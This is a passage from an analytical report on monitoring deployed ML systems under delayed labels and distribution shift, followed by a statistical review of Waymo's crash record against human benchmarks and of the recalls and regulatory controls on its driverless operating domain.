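Labels can also arrive long after the decision. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. If the bank's model takes 1,000 actions a day, the monitor in the first row of the table needs only about five days of traffic. But if labels arrive 30 days late, the model takes another 30,000 actions during the delay, with about 3,000 more errors above the limit. Labelling a larger share of cases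 would not shorten that delay.

Under selective prediction, people label only the low-confidence cases in their ordinary work. To learn whether the model is still right when it is confident, the bank has to pay someone to check a random sample of the actions the model took alone.

### What the inputs can reveal

Because labels are scarce, many operators watch the inputs and the model's outputs instead. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 papers, describe both as common proxies for performance. A proxy of this kind detects some changes and misses others:

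| Change | Visible without labels? | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes, but it may be harmless | Reweight by input, if the old data include similar cases |
| Prevalence shift | Partly, through the mix of inputs and outputs | Reweight by class |
| Concept shift with the same inputs | No | Collect fresh labels |

Solozobov tested the last row on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. When the outcomes changed but the applications did not, four monitors of inputs, scores and confidence did not change at all, because the model's scores depend only on the applications and none of the monitors used outcomes. This matters in practice because fraudsters try to make their transactions look ordinary. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, also warns against estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence. That method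 assumes good calibration, which concept shift destroys, so it tends to overestimate performance when performance has fallen.

Input monitors also raise alarms about harmless changes. Cao took a model that predicted incomes in California with an error rate of 17.1% and applied it to Washington, DC, and South Dakota. The average inputs in both places differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in Washington and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. Cao therefore uses a change in inputs to trigger extra labelling and raises an alarm only if the labels show more errors. This speeds up detection when a harmful change also alters the inputs, but after a harmless change the monitor may require nearly every label.

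Out-of-distribution detection applies a similar check to single cases. A detector might measure how far an input is from the nearest training examples, or how badly a network trained to reconstruct ordinary inputs reproduces it. If the input is too unusual, the system can switch to a safer mode or ask a person to decide. This is useful alongside a confidence threshold because a model can be very confident about an input unlike any in its training data.

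In their survey of these detectors for safety-critical systems, Hodge and colleagues caution against equating "unfamiliar" with "unsafe". A system may handle an unfamiliar input well and mishandle a familiar-looking one because of a gap in what it learned. The hardest inputs to detect are those that resemble the training data but mean something different. For example, a request to cancel a train ticket may look to the bank's classifier much like one to cancel a card. A detector made more sensitive to such differences may also react to harmless noise. Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety, since a system that fails 1% of the time can still cause serious harm. They recommend setting required detection and false-alarm rates in advance, which at least gives an assessor something to test.

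### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

An operator can retrain a model when it suspects a change or on a fixed schedule. In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) compared the two approaches on 1.35 million loans. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans issued before 2010, then tracked its performance on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. Under the selective policy, they intervened only when the inputs had changed enough, and in moderate cases only if calibration had also worsened. To total the interventions, they counted each retraining as 5 units and each recalibration, which adjusts the probabilities without changing how the model ranks borrowers, as 1.

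| Policy | Average AUC | Cost | Average yearly change in AUC and calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Retraining every year | 0.661 | 45 | 0.031 |
| Selective intervention | 0.641 | 12 | 0.029 |

The selective policy involved one retraining and two recalibrations. Those cost 7 units, so the total of 12 probably includes the initial training. The policy achieved about 62% of yearly retraining's improvement in AUC at 27% of its cost. Rahman and Tabassum emphasise that it was also the most stable policy, but the evidence for this is weak. With only nine years of data, the confidence intervals for the two policies overlap almost completely. The stability measure also counts improvements as instability, and when the researchers counted only declines, yearly retraining did slightly better.

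The comparison also favours the selective policy because the researchers chose its thresholds using the same nine years on which they judged it, which a real lender could not do. They also assumed that each year's defaults were known at the end of that year, whereas a lender might wait one to three years. Both policies need those outcomes, but the delay would also make a trigger based on poor calibration go off late.

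In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared scheduled and triggered retraining, allowing each the same number of retrainings, in 3,933 simulations on artificial data, network attacks and Lending Club loans. When the model stayed fixed between retrainings, scheduled retraining gave higher accuracy after both sudden and gradual changes, by about 9 to 16 percentage points on the artificial data. One type of trigger used most of its retrainings on random noise before the real change, and another missed gradual change. Triggers did better only when the data alternated between two patterns. The choice hardly mattered for a simple model that learned from every new case, but this result assumed that the right answer arrived immediately.

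Both studies thus favour the schedule on accuracy, while Rahman and Tabassum's results favour the trigger on cost. Accuracy probably matters more for a model that acts alone, and a schedule also doesn't depend on a detector that may miss the change. A retrained model's scores may mean something different, so the operator needs fresh labels to certify its threshold before letting it act alone again.

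### What monitoring can promise

An operator who keeps labelling a random sample of the actions a model takes alone can count on detecting a rise in the error rate of a given size after roughly a given number of actions, but cannot guarantee that the model will stay within its error limit. A regulator or hospital board that lets a model act alone can therefore ask how many wrong actions would take effect before anyone noticed, including those taken while waiting for labels.

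If that number is too high, the operator can label more cases, which helps when labels arrive quickly but are few. When labels are slow, a cap like the one suggested for Zillow helps more. The board can also restrict unreviewed action to decisions that staff can reverse, so that they can still correct mistakes if an alarm comes late. Input monitors are useful for prompting an earlier check, but the absence of an alarm from one should never count as evidence that the error rate is unchanged. If the operator stops checking the model's confident decisions, the model's permission to act alone should end too.

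## Waymo's crash record and how many miles are enough

A bank's classifier can pass a doubtful message to a member of staff, but a driverless taxi has to decide what to do when a cyclist swerves in front of it. Its driving is unreviewed action, the top step of the ladder of authority. The operator learns about a crash quickly, whereas a lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower will default. But the worst crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance to estimate their rate.

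### The RAND calculation

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are no more dangerous than human drivers. In 2013, 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles driven.

The rule of three, with miles in place of cases, gives the distance. If F is the human death rate per mile, a fleet has to drive n miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no deadlier than human drivers:

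n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a single one | Miles needed to show a rate 20% below the human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
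| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A test based on less severe crashes needs fewer miles because the distance required is inversely proportional to the crash rate. People report about 70 injuries for every death, so a test based on injuries needs about a seventieth of the miles needed for one based on deaths.

The third column assumes a perfect record, but even a fleet half as deadly as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The last column allows for failures and gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Smaller improvements take far more miles to detect, and a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion. The human rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so cars that beat today's drivers might not beat those of the next decade.

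Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before releasing them. Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but its cars drove only about 74,000 miles there without a human driver that year, so the company at first had to rely on a safety case that drew on other kinds of tests. Nearly all the statistical evidence came after the cars were already allowed to drive without a human.

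### Waymo's figures through June 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
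|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |

Although three serious crashes is a small number, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between 3 and 58. If the benchmark is right, the true rate of serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99% below the human rate.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over this distance, so even with no deaths, Waymo would be just short of their 275 million miles. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury figure but does not report them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

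A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, especially because the software doesn't drink or get distracted. Waymo also cites a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation of crashes between human drivers leaves out any crashes that only a software fault would cause.

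### Building a human benchmark

With gaps this large, errors in the human benchmark matter more than chance. Waymo's researchers start with police reports and official traffic estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, while a collision between a human driver and a Waymo usually adds only one to Waymo's. US crashes involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so dividing crashes by miles would nearly halve the human rate and make Waymo look worse than it is.

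The researchers then adjust for location, because crowded streets have more crashes per mile. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they do a quarter of their driving downtown, they average three. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, its fair benchmark is five. This weighting depends on estimates of how much people drive in each small area. If those estimates are too low where Waymo drives most, the human crash rate there will look too high and exaggerate Waymo's advantage. The weighting also cannot correct for differences within an area, such as Waymo's cars taking an easier route around a bad junction.

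The published benchmark does not adjust for time of day, which probably makes Waymo look worse. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), its fleet does proportionally four times as much overnight driving as the average person, and human crash rates are highest between midnight and 4 a.m. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used hourly traffic data to estimate that people driving in the same places and at the same times as Waymo would have crash rates 1.41 to 1.71 times those of the overall population. Against that benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes over 127 million miles (95% confidence interval, 77% to 88%).

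The researchers also adjust for crashes not reported to the police. An estimated 32% of injury crashes nationally go unreported, so they divide the reported rate by 0.68, which raises the benchmark by 47%. If drivers in Waymo's cities report more of their crashes than the national average, this adjustment overstates Waymo's advantage, but without it the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The researchers don't make this adjustment for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may understate Waymo's advantage.

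The benchmark also excludes freeways. Across the 50 largest US urban areas, human drivers have 2.3 times as many fatal crashes per mile on surface streets as on freeways, so including freeway driving would lower the human rate. Excluding it is fair as long as Waymo's miles are also on surface streets. If many of them were on freeways, the comparison would favor Waymo because freeway driving is easier. Either way, the comparison doesn't show how safely Waymo's cars drive on freeways.

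The human drivers in the benchmark include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. This is the right comparison for estimating Waymo's effect on safety on today's roads, but a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The cars' age seems to matter little. Waymo describes an insurance study covering 25 million miles in which its injury claims were 92% below those of all human-driven vehicles and 90% below those of recent human-driven models. No comparable data exist for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

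### The Insurance Institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), in July 2026. It used the crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator. The reports covered July 2021 to December 2024, and Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in that period.

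During that period, companies had to report almost any contact. One report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept doubtful cases, which could raise Waymo's count, and made no adjustment for crashes that human drivers fail to report. They had 736 crashes from all companies after removing duplicates and incidents that were not crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They judged 159 of these reportable or possibly reportable, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

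That is 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The result depends on which crashes the researchers judged reportable. They counted 64 of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes. If they had counted all of them, Waymo's crash rate would have been about 80% higher than the human rate. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes, so the conclusion would reverse only if the researchers had wrongly excluded more than about 139 of the 308 they left out.

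The analysis was independent of Waymo, but it relied on mileage that Waymo supplied and on Waymo's reports of its own crashes. Waymo's injury figures also look better because robotaxis often drive empty. Nobody was aboard in 31 of the 64 crashes, and 81% of those caused no reported injury, compared with 55% of the crashes with passengers aboard. Having fewer people at risk is a real benefit, but it does not mean that the software drives better. The fall in crashes of all kinds and Waymo's similar fall in airbag deployments are better evidence that it does.

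The overall reduction conceals large differences between cities:

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo's reportable crashes | Waymo's crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% more |

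Pooling the cities had little effect on the total, even though Los Angeles accounted for 41% of the human miles and only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's miles in each city gives a reduction of 67% instead of 68%.

San Francisco's smaller reduction probably owes a lot to the choice of benchmark. Waymo's cars drove mostly in the city itself, while the institute's human figures also cover Oakland and other surrounding areas. The human injury-crash rates in the two analyses show how much this matters:

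| City | Waymo's benchmark, per million miles | The same without the adjustment for unreported crashes | IIHS benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the adjustment for unreported crashes explains the whole difference between the two benchmarks. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times the institute's after removing that adjustment. The most likely reason is that Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to dense streets. It is probably closer to the risk on the streets Waymo's cars use, but it relies more on modelling. Waymo's rate in San Francisco through June 2026 was 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about half of even the institute's figure, so the conclusion is the same with either benchmark.

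### Two crashes in Austin

The 4% increase in Austin comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with an expected 1.93 for human drivers over the same distance. One fewer crash would have put Waymo's rate 48% below the human rate, and one more would have put it 55% above. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. If Waymo's true crash rate in Austin were 68% below the human rate, as it was overall, there would still be about a one in eight chance of two or more crashes over that distance.

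By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin, 38 times as far as in the earlier result, and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark. This does not contradict the earlier result, because the institute counted any crash that a person would report to the police, whether or not it hurt anyone, and neither of the two crashes it counted caused an injury. Waymo's figure covers only injury crashes, over a longer period and against a higher benchmark.

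The later figures make bad luck a good explanation for the first result, but they cannot show that the cars were already safe in 2024. The early miles are less than 3% of the Austin total, so a poor record over those miles would hardly change the overall crash figures.

### Mixing software versions

The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software. More than half of the miles were driven after September 2025, so the total mostly reflects fairly recent versions. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that studies of automatic braking routinely combine several manufacturers' systems. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much the service as a whole has reduced crashes, but it provides weaker evidence about a version that Waymo has not yet released, which Waymo assesses separately through its safety case.

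Changes in the crash rate between software versions are also hard to distinguish from luck. In the institute's data, Waymo's crash rate fell by a third between 2023 and 2024. Better software may explain the drop, but there were only 16 crashes in 2023, and chance could easily produce a drop that large.

A fleet of Waymo's size can at least detect some bad updates quickly. It now drives about ten million miles every three weeks and, at its average rate, would have about seven injury crashes in that time. If an update to every car doubled the rate, there would be about 13. An alarm set to go off at 12 crashes would catch the increase about two times in three, and would go off about 4% of the time if the rate had not changed. Serious crashes are too rare for this method. Waymo has had about one per 90 million miles, so doubling the rate would add only about one crash in six months.

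### Predicting a new city

Waymo's injury-crash rate has varied much less between cities than the human rate has. Across its five areas, Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. It is therefore reasonable to expect a rate in or near Waymo's range in a similar city, but the percentage reduction from the human rate would depend on how dangerous the city's human drivers are, which varies widely. On surface streets, for example, drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston.

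Waymo's record in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles, is some evidence that its safety carries over to other cities. Its rate there is 0.81 injury crashes per million miles, 87% below the benchmark. But Waymo chose all five areas, and none of them gets much snow, so its record provides no evidence about driving on snowy roads. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate.

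A new city could also collect its own evidence, though the miles needed vary widely by outcome. With a human crash rate like the one in Waymo's Austin benchmark, about 0.9 million miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that the cars are no worse than people. Showing the same for serious injuries would take about 18 million miles without one, and Austin has passed that distance with none. Atlanta has had none either, but it has not reached the nearly 14 million miles it would need by the same calculation, so its "100% fewer" serious crashes could still be luck. Collecting enough evidence on deaths might take a single city many years. Where the human rate is a third of the national average, as in Boston, the RAND calculation would require roughly 800 million miles without a death.

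Until then, the pooled figures could hide a problem in the new city. If the city contributed one million miles and had four times Waymo's usual rate of injury crashes, the pooled rate would rise by only about 1%. Regulators would need to see the city's own figures from the start, even though those would be too imprecise at first to prove that the cars were safe.

### The missing miles of other companies

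Public data don't allow these comparisons for Waymo's competitors, because US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) criticises this gap and notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. Teoh and colleagues found ten reportable crashes involving cars from Zoox, another robotaxi company, including crashes with a human supervisor aboard. Judging that record requires knowing the mileage, since ten crashes would be good over ten million miles but terrible over one million.

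Waymo's results cannot show how safe another company's cars are, since those cars use different software and sensors. A company with a good record also has more reason to publish its mileage, so the available figures may be better than the industry's average. Teoh and colleagues recommend requiring companies to report mileage by month and location, with separate totals for driving with and without a human supervisor. They also want standard descriptions of damage, because reading every crash report by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. David Harkey, the institute's president, said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

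## Waymo's operating limits and the failures found as they widened

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they kept driving into lanes that road crews had closed. Over 271 million miles, the cars had still crashed far less often per mile than human drivers. But that average is little evidence of how the cars handle rare situations, and they met more of these as Waymo expanded to faster roads and worse weather.

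### What an operational design domain contains

The term "operational design domain" comes from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that sorts driving automation into six levels. A driving system's domain can limit geography, weather and time of day, and can require certain road or traffic features to be present or absent. A hypothetical robotaxi's domain might allow mapped city streets with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day or night, in light rain but not snow.

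Waymo's cars are at level 4, meaning they drive without human backup but only inside their domain. A level 5 car would have no such limits. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company decides whether its cars are ready by analyzing the risks in a particular domain, so a car that is ready for one city may not be ready for another.

How a car stays inside its domain depends on the type of limit. A geographic boundary is easy to enforce because the software never plans a route across it. The operator can follow weather forecasts and suspend service, and the car's sensors can detect heavy rain or fog. Temporary hazards are harder because the map may be out of date. It may still show a lane as open an hour after a crew closed it, so the car has to recognise the cones.

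If conditions move outside the domain during a trip, nobody is in the driver's seat to take over, so the car has to reach what the standard calls a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping in the safest place it can find. Stopping can also cause problems. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) considers a driverless truck that police divert from a freeway. The detour may be outside the truck's domain, so the truck might have to stop when police need it to keep moving.

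### How Waymo widens its domain

*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo expands through closed-course trials and then phased testing on public roads. In a new city, people usually drive the cars first to map the streets. The cars then drive themselves with a trained specialist behind the wheel, later carry employees with nobody in the driver's seat, and finally carry the public. Waymo used the same approach for freeways. Its employees began riding without a driver on Phoenix freeways in early 2024, and public rides began in November 2025. eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reported that no other US company had offered such rides. Waymo has tested in snow with specialists aboard in places including Michigan and upstate New York.

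A safety case is meant to justify each step. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) gives its three elements as requirements, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A small invented part of a safety case for freeways might look like this:

1. Requirement: the car does not enter a closed lane.
2. Evidence: it stayed out in 5,000 simulated closures, 200 closures on a test track and 100 real ones with a specialist aboard.
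3. Argument: these closures resemble the ones that the cars will meet in service, and the car's record on them is good enough.

Distribution shift weakens the argument from test results to safety more than it weakens the results themselves. If every road closure in testing had an unbroken row of cones but real crews leave gaps, the results can be accurate and the conclusion still wrong. Waymo has a procedure for assessing how credible its safety cases are. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025) explains that the company treats a system's safety at release as an acceptable prediction, and that confidence in the prediction grows as the cars are used.

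California added a safety case requirement to its autonomous vehicle rules in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars need 50,000 test miles with a safety driver, another 50,000 without one, and a structured safety case before commercial service. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* specifies that the miles with a driver must be spread throughout the intended domain.

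The mileage requirement can reveal only gross faults. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash rules out only rates above 60 crashes per million miles, about 15 times the human rate the IIHS found in Waymo's cities. The same distance might include only a few flooded roads or police officers directing traffic. Most of the evidence of safety therefore has to come from the safety case.

### School buses and a faulty update

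Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped for these buses but drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains why. Waymo had already programmed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August then changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the path.

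The first known case of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus was on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted a federal inquiry on 17 October. Waymo sent a fix to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

This fault came from a software change within the same operating domain, so limits on streets or weather would not have prevented it. The cars' earlier good behaviour around buses was evidence about a different version of the software.

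The violations continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board is examining incidents in Austin, including two from January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix.

The fix may have reduced incidents despite that count. The update ended eight weeks after the first known incident, and the query opened almost a year later. Even if the fix had cut weekly incidents by 80%, more than half of the total could still have come after it. Waymo's fleet also grew over the year, so its cars presumably met more buses. To measure the fix's effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met before and after it. But the later incidents show that the cars still broke the law around school buses, whether because the fix was incomplete or because the behaviour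 had other causes that Waymo had not found.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept it away, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. Nobody was hurt.

The software detected the water but responded wrongly, which illustrates Hodge and colleagues' warning that detecting an unusual input is not the same as handling it safely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), another Waymo filing, describes the defect as a tendency on faster roads to slow but not stop for such water. Stopping on a fast road risks a collision from behind, which may explain this behavior, although the filing does not give a reason.

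Waymo narrowed the domain the same day by changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. It also recalled all 3,791 driverless cars. According to the filing, the changes to the maps and weather controls were an interim remedy that modified the "approved scope of operation". NHTSA later reminded Waymo by letter that it still had to describe the final remedy.

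A smaller operating domain can make the cars safer immediately, before engineers know how to correct the software. KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026) quotes the company as saying it is limiting access to areas where flash floods might occur. Safety then depends partly on predicting the floods correctly. If a road floods unexpectedly, the car still has to stop, and it may fail to do so until the final fix arrives.

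### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had three rounds of freeway problems and added safeguards or restrictions after each. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the first two. Six times across 11 and 19 April 2026, cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

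According to the filing, the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better recognition alone would not correct the second fault, because a car can identify a closed lane and still enter it. Waymo's update therefore also changed the car's priorities and made it slow down if it might be in a construction zone. The company gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. It started updating the 3,871 affected cars on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

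The third round came in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or injury. In one incident near Burlingame, three cars entered an active closure. Around the same time, another car tried to pass a rolling roadblock on Interstate 280. Police create a rolling roadblock by weaving across every lane with their lights on, to slow the traffic behind them while crews clear the road ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

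After California's ban, Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere. It then filed two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. One concerned closed lanes and had no permanent remedy when Waymo announced it on 20 November. The other concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions but then had its view of the officer blocked. Waymo finished updating the cars for the traffic-officer recall on 6 November, before filing it.

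The failures in the autumn suggest that Waymo reopened freeways in June on too little evidence, or on the wrong kind. Freeway miles are a poor measure of whether a car can handle closures, because most of those miles have none. A better measure is how many closures the cars encountered and how many they entered. By the rule of three, 300 independent closures without an incursion would show that the cars enter fewer than 1% of them. Several cars passing the same row of cones would count as roughly one closure. If the fleet encountered 500 closures a week, even a 1% failure rate would mean about five incursions a week, so Waymo might reasonably need thousands of closures without an incursion.

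### Why the average crash rate barely moves

The closed-lane incidents did not affect Waymo's crash rate, because none of them was a crash. They also happened on freeways, which the company's human benchmark excludes. Even a rare situation that did cause crashes could leave the average crash rate almost unchanged.

Suppose Waymo's cars meet a certain kind of police roadblock once per million miles, and one encounter in 20 ends in an injury. Over 271 million miles, that would add about 14 injury crashes to Waymo's 183. The company's reported reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would fall only from 82% to 81%, but no police force would accept a one in 20 chance of injury at each such roadblock.

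The average also gives every injury crash the same weight. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough given the school, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. In the crash statistics, this collision counts the same as one causing a minor injury on an empty road at night.

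Human drivers also pass school buses illegally and drive into floods, and Waymo's Safety Board considered how often they pass buses illegally before it decided on the school bus recall. Comparing Waymo with human drivers helps show whether robotaxis make the roads safer overall, and the crash record suggests that they do. That is a strong reason to keep the service running but a weak reason to leave a known fault in it, because a software fault, unlike one driver's mistake, can send seven cars into construction zones on the same day.

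### Inside the domain, outside it, or never named

The failures relate to Waymo's operating domain in different ways and need different remedies. Classifying them takes some judgement because the filings do not include Waymo's full list of operating conditions. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Waymo Operational Design Domain Map* shows where the cars may drive, but not every condition in which they may drive there.

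| Failure | Relation to the domain | Suitable first response |
|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | Inside: ordinary streets and a familiar traffic law | Restore the older software or correct the new release, then test it on stopped buses |
| Driving in a closed freeway lane | Outside: the freeway was permitted, but the closed lane was not open to traffic | Improve how the car detects and respects the boundary |
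| Entering floodwater on a fast road | Apparently not named clearly enough: Waymo excluded more flood-prone conditions afterwards | Add the condition to the limits until the software can handle it |
| Misreading police roadblocks and hand signals | Probably not named: the place was permitted, but people had changed the rules on the spot | Suspend the affected driving if possible, and collect examples for testing |

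The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix by changing the operating limits. Limits on roads, speeds and weather can exclude freeways, but an officer may start directing traffic at any junction. Hogan argues that driving is partly a social behaviour, in which people wave each other through and improvise when a traffic light fails. A car that carries passengers in a city has to cope with these situations because nobody can predict where they will happen.

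If an operator excludes each condition that causes a failure, it can always claim that its cars are safe within their domain, because no failure could ever count against that claim. Excluding the condition quickly is still right for safety, but the operator should judge its safety case against the limits in force when the failure happened. Otherwise, the failure in the San Antonio flood would no longer count as evidence once Waymo changed its limits.

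### Who may widen a domain and who may narrow it

In California, Waymo needs approval from two agencies to carry paying passengers in a new area without a driver. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes each agency's role. The DMV decides whether the cars may operate there, and must be satisfied that they do not pose an unreasonable risk. The commission reviews the plan for keeping passengers safe. When Waymo applied in December 2022, its operating area included San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. It grew to include parts of Los Angeles in 2024 and San José in 2025. In November 2025 the DMV approved much more of the state and a new vehicle, but the commission did not approve the matching passenger plan until August 2026. Inside Global Tech lists seven kinds of changes that require a modified permit, including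 a change in the days of operation.

Local bodies can object to Waymo's operations but have no veto over them. San Diego's transit agency protested that stalled robotaxis could block its buses and trolleys, citing a December 2025 power outage in San Francisco. The commission's staff ruled this outside the scope of their review because the DMV oversees whether the cars can operate safely on public roads, but they asked Waymo for more detail about protecting passengers during disruptions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that a Texas school district wanted Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the problem of its cars illegally passing school buses was fixed.

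Narrowing a domain is faster, and more people can do it:

- Waymo can withdraw its cars from a road or type of weather at any time, as it did within a day in San Antonio.
- The DMV can limit an operator's locations, speeds, weather or fleet size under the April 2026 rules.
- Local emergency officials in California can close an area to driverless cars during an incident, and operators must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the message.
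- NHTSA can investigate a defect and order a recall, although Waymo filed all of the recalls described here voluntarily.

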